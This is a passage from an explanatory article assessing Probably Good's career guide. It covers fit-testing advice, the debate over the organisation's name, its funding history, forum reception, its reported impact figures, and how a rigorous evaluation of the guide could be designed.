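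The next step is to test fit, starting with the quickest tests. A conversation with someone in the job takes an hour and a small project takes a weekend, so both should come before a degree or a move abroad. *How to make career decisions and have impact* recommends tests whose results are hard to predict, since they are likely to teach the most. An aspiring researcher who already knows they enjoy reading papers would learn more from writing a short one and asking an expert to criticise it.

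When further tests seem unlikely to change the ranking, it is time to choose. 80,000 Hours' *Summary* of its career guide advises people to explore until they feel ready to bet on one path for at least a few years. If two jobs are nearly level, the one that is easier to leave has an advantage, because a mistake would be easier to correct. The plan should also cover what to do if the choice fails. In the Centre for Effective Altruism's programme *Make your high-impact career pivot*, which also uses SELF, participants prepare a plan A, a plan B and a backup.

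A plan also needs a review date, because fit and efficacy become clearer once the work begins. For a job search, Probably Good suggests a cut-off such as 30 applications or 50 hours of work. Someone who regularly fails at the work test stage should practise for those tests, while someone who never gets past the first stage may need better application materials, different roles or more experience. For the vaccine job, a year might be long enough to see whether more children are getting their vaccines and whether the manager still wants the job.

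## How the guide was received and what is known of its effect

Far more people have commented publicly on Probably Good as a whole than on its career guide. There appears to be no published study of whether reading the guide changes people's careers. Probably Good has published figures for career changes, but they cover all its services together.

### The dispute over the name

The November 2020 launch announcement drew 75 comments on the Effective Altruism Forum, including a long argument about the name. The guide did not exist yet, so critics judged only the plans and how the founders presented them.

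One reader, whose comment received about 75 upvotes, objected that the name Probably Good didn't indicate the subject, since "probably good" advice could be about donations, relationships or presents. The reader also thought the name suggested a lack of ambition. Another reader would have felt embarrassed to refer anyone to an organisation with a jokey name, and had at first mistaken the post's title, "A New Career Guidance Organization: Probably Good", for a favourable review. The founders changed the post's title.

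Probably Good's founders replied that the name might put some people off, but they worried more about readers trusting the advice too much and following it without enough thought. They argued that an organisation can show in other ways that its work is careful, but has very few ways to make people less certain of its advice. 80,000 Hours had stated its uncertainty clearly and repeatedly without the effect it wanted. The founders had also learned to set expectations in the first few minutes of an advising call, because they were very hard to correct after half an hour. The first critic answered that 80,000 Hours' experience could also count against the name, because if explicit warnings don't work, a hint in the name may not either.

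Neither side had much evidence. The founders had tried the name on a number of people, including some who did not know effective altruism, sometimes without saying that the project was theirs. They reported that it did better than the alternatives and that few people raised the critics' objections. These people were probably closer to the intended audience than forum voters, but the founders gave no numbers. Probably Good kept the name, though nobody tested whether it makes readers rely less heavily on the advice, which was the main argument for it.

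### The recurring question about 80,000 Hours

In 2023, 2024 and 2026, readers asked how Probably Good differed from 80,000 Hours. In 2025, someone asked which of the two to approach for personal advice, and Probably Good suggested applying to both.

In 2024, a reader asked whether a longtermist would have any reason to choose Probably Good's article on a topic if 80,000 Hours also had one. Probably Good largely conceded the point by referring such readers to 80,000 Hours. In 2023, it had said that its greater uncertainty affected how it made recommendations and which paths it was open to. Another reader asked for specifics but got no reply.

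Coefficient Giving's *How Three Grantees Are Helping People Find High-Impact Careers* (2026) describes Probably Good as increasingly valuable to young professionals interested in global health and animal welfare because 80,000 Hours has shifted its focus to AI. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is Probably Good's main known funder. This argument supports having a second organisation, but it doesn't show that the guide is more useful than 80,000 Hours' older material on these causes.

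### Funding

Open Philanthropy had given Probably Good $300,000 by July 2022. Three later grants brought the total to just over $3 million.

| Date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| February 2022 | $300,000 | General support |
| February 2023 | $455,800 | Online content, including career guides |
| May 2024 | $250,000 | Online content, including career guides and profiles |
| September 2024 | $2,000,000 over two years | General support |

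Open Philanthropy's *Probably Good — General Support* (2022) mentions the guide, when only some of its chapters existed. The grants of 2023 and May 2024 paid specifically for online content and together make up a little under a quarter of the total. Open Philanthropy's *Probably Good General Support 2024* (2024) covers advising and the job board as well as guides.

The funder presumably thinks well of Probably Good, since it returned three times, the last time with much more money. But the grant descriptions don't estimate how many careers the guide has changed. Coefficient Giving's *Going Bigger* (2026) reports that the careers organisations it supports collectively exceeded expectations in 2025, on measures including career changes and changes of plan. The report gives no separate result for Probably Good, and its open questions include how much to value different types of career shift.

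### Interest in the guide itself

Forum scores give a rough idea of what interested one community. The table shows the points and comments on some of Probably Good's announcements.

| Announcement | Date | Points | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two chapters of the guide | July 2022 | 36 | 0 |
| Completed guide, new website and advising | May 2023 | 136 | 6 |
| Condensed series | April 2024 | 79 | 2 |
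| Job board | May 2024 | 141 | 25 |
| Guides to getting a job | March 2025 | 90 | 3 |
| Return of advising | April 2025 | 104 | 5 |
| Revised guide | July 2025 | 38 | 0 |

Posts about the guide alone scored well below those about services. The scores are weak evidence about the guide's quality, because people were voting on announcements and may never have opened the guide. The guide is also largely for people who don't read the forum. Many forum users already know the basic ideas, so they have more use for a list of vacancies than for an introduction.

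Other organisations have referred to the guide or reused its material. BetterEvaluation mentions it in a career guide for evaluators, but describes the contents without assessing them. Christians for Impact added the parable of the talents to its adaptation of the career capital page. The EA Handbook, a collection of introductory readings, posted Probably Good's article on marginal impact in August 2022, and EA Italy posted an article in Italian with the same title five months later. These editors evidently thought the explanations were clear enough to reuse. But the adaptations take single concepts, so they provide little evidence of how well the full sequence from values to a plan works.

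University groups have shown interest mainly in Probably Good's advising. In 2025, an organiser at the University of Chicago asked whether Probably Good could advise everyone who finished the group's introductory course, about 13 people a quarter. Probably Good said it could and also offered to run workshops for the group. The exchange doesn't show whether the group uses the guide.

Other careers advisers also seem to think of Probably Good mainly as a service. Career Advising Meta Forum's *EA Career Advising Ecosystem Mapping* compiles resources that advisers listed at a conference in London in 2025. It lists Probably Good's job board and puts its advisees at about 500 a year, compared with 1,400 to 1,600 for 80,000 Hours. It recommends 80,000 Hours' career guide to people new to effective altruism, but doesn't list Probably Good's guide separately. The compilers warn that the list isn't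 exhaustive, but the advisers knew of Probably Good because it had attended the forum's meetings.

### What grew tenfold

Probably Good (2026) shared highlights of an internal impact assessment in *We grew ~10x last year* on 5 May 2026. It reported that over roughly a year and a half it had helped more than 85 people move into impactful careers and more than 190 change their career plans. It also counted more than 380 people who took over 1,100 smaller steps, such as volunteering, donating or learning a skill.

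Career transitions grew 17-fold compared with the previous evaluation period, clicks on the job board 38-fold to over 150,000 a year, and newsletter subscribers 29-fold to over 13,000. None of these measures matches the "10x" in the title. Such large multiples were possible because the starting points were low. Dividing the totals by the multiples gives about five career transitions in the earlier period and about 450 newsletter subscribers. The multiples also depend on the baseline chosen. A month earlier, *Launching a massively improved version of our job board* had put the board's growth at more than fivefold, comparing the latest 12 months with the 12 before.

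None of these figures is specific to the guide. Probably Good said only that it had overhauled its key content and then concentrated on the newsletter. It did not report how many people read or finished the guide, or how many of the 85 had used it. Some of the 85 may have learned the guide's ideas from the advisers, who held more than 500 calls, or from the workshops, which over 380 people attended and which included a session on the SELF framework.

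The figures also depend on how Probably Good decides that it helped. When a reader asked about this, it said it asks people how likely they were to make the change without its services, and also looks at their comments and which services they used. It called the method "very much a work in progress". It did not say whether it had already reduced the figure of 85 to allow for people who would have moved anyway. If it had not, and the people counted had on average a 60% chance of making the same move without help, its services would account for only 34 of the moves.

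In *We're scaling our job board to help people find impactful roles*, Probably Good asks users to send a short email if they land a job through the board, and asks employers to include it among the answers when they ask applicants where they heard of a role. Many people won't write, so the count of successes may be too low. Those who do are likely to be the most grateful, and may give the board more credit than it deserves.

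### People who say it helped

The most detailed success story is about a career profile, not the main guide. In late 2021, Miri Muntean, an implementation consultant, found Probably Good's guide to nonprofit entrepreneurship. Muntean had always thought of founding an organisation as something to do later, with more experience or a perfect idea. Coefficient Giving reports that Muntean credits Probably Good's resources with helping in the decision to apply to a charity incubation programme.

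After finishing the programme in 2024, Muntean co-founded the Access to Medicines Initiative, which works to keep contraceptives in stock at public clinics. The charity helped the Nigerian state of Katsina pass a policy to fund contraceptives, and is expanding to another 750 health facilities. Coefficient Giving projects that this work will save over 100 lives in a year.

This is good evidence that something Probably Good wrote influenced a career, but it is much less clear how much of the later benefit it caused. Muntean already wanted to be an entrepreneur, and the incubator supplied training and a seed grant. A funder will also naturally choose a successful case to show the value of its grants, and there is no count of readers of the same profile who tried this path and failed, or who never tried.

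Accounts of the advising are also favourable. *Why you should apply for career advising* is by someone who was sceptical and applied mainly because a friend suggested it. The call lasted less than an hour and left the writer with a clearer plan and more motivation. The writer had found the preparatory form boring, but writing down the obvious options made it easier to consider others during the call. This gives some support to the guide's written exercises, which ask for similar reflection, although the writer also had an adviser to discuss the answers with. The account was written just after the call, too early to know whether the plan would lead to a job.

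The comments on that post show how easily credit can go to the wrong programme. The writer had attributed donation pledges to advising by Animal Advocacy Careers, but someone from that organisation said the pledges came from a separate advertising campaign. They said its advising in 2024 had led to eight career changes that it knew of.

### What a sound evaluation would need

80,000 Hours tried to measure its own effect at a similar stage. In one survey, 66 of 205 respondents said that 80,000 Hours had caused them to change their career plans significantly (80,000 Hours, 2014). 80,000 Hours' *Plan change analysis and cost effectiveness* (2014) combined these answers with other records and counted 107 significant plan changes by the end of 2013. A change counted only if the person's plans had shifted by about 20% and 80,000 Hours could plausibly have caused the shift.

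The analysis found evidence that online content can change career plans even without coaching, which is encouraging for any online guide. But 80,000 Hours judged its own cases, warned of bias, and struggled to separate the effects of its articles, coaching and events. People may also not carry out their new plans. Another difficulty is that people draw on many sources. In 80,000 Hours' 2022 user survey, 59% of respondents said the Centre for Effective Altruism had also influenced their plans, and 64% named the Effective Altruism Forum. If every organisation counts the same person as a success, the total will exceed the number of careers that changed.

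A sound evaluation of the guide would need a comparison group, because people who read a long career guide are already more likely than others to change jobs. Probably Good can't keep anyone from reading a free website, but it could email the guide in parts to a random half of its new subscribers. It would then compare everyone in the two halves, including those who never opened the emails. Because the split was random, the half that wasn't sent the emails would show roughly what the other half would have done without them.

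The trial would have to be large. If 5% of subscribers would move into a high-impact job within two years without the guide and 7% would with it, the trial would need about 2,200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If only half the recipients read the guide, the difference would shrink to one percentage point and the trial would need about 8,100 people in each group, which is more in total than the newsletter has subscribers.

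Researchers would also have to follow up on actual jobs, perhaps after one and two years, and keep contacting people who don't reply, since those with good news are more likely to answer. Someone who doesn't know which group a person was in should judge whether the new job is better. Agnosticism complicates this judgement, because a move from malaria work to AI safety is better by some values and worse by others. One solution is to record each person's values at the start and judge the job by those. In 2020, Probably Good listed how to evaluate its success among its most critical open questions, and expected to need different answers for the short and long term.

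For a simpler survey, Probably Good could ask readers for their current plan before they start the guide, then ask a year later which chapters they read, whether they did the exercises and what job they have. This would show how many readers get as far as making a plan and where the others stop, but without a comparison group it wouldn't establish that the guide caused any change.
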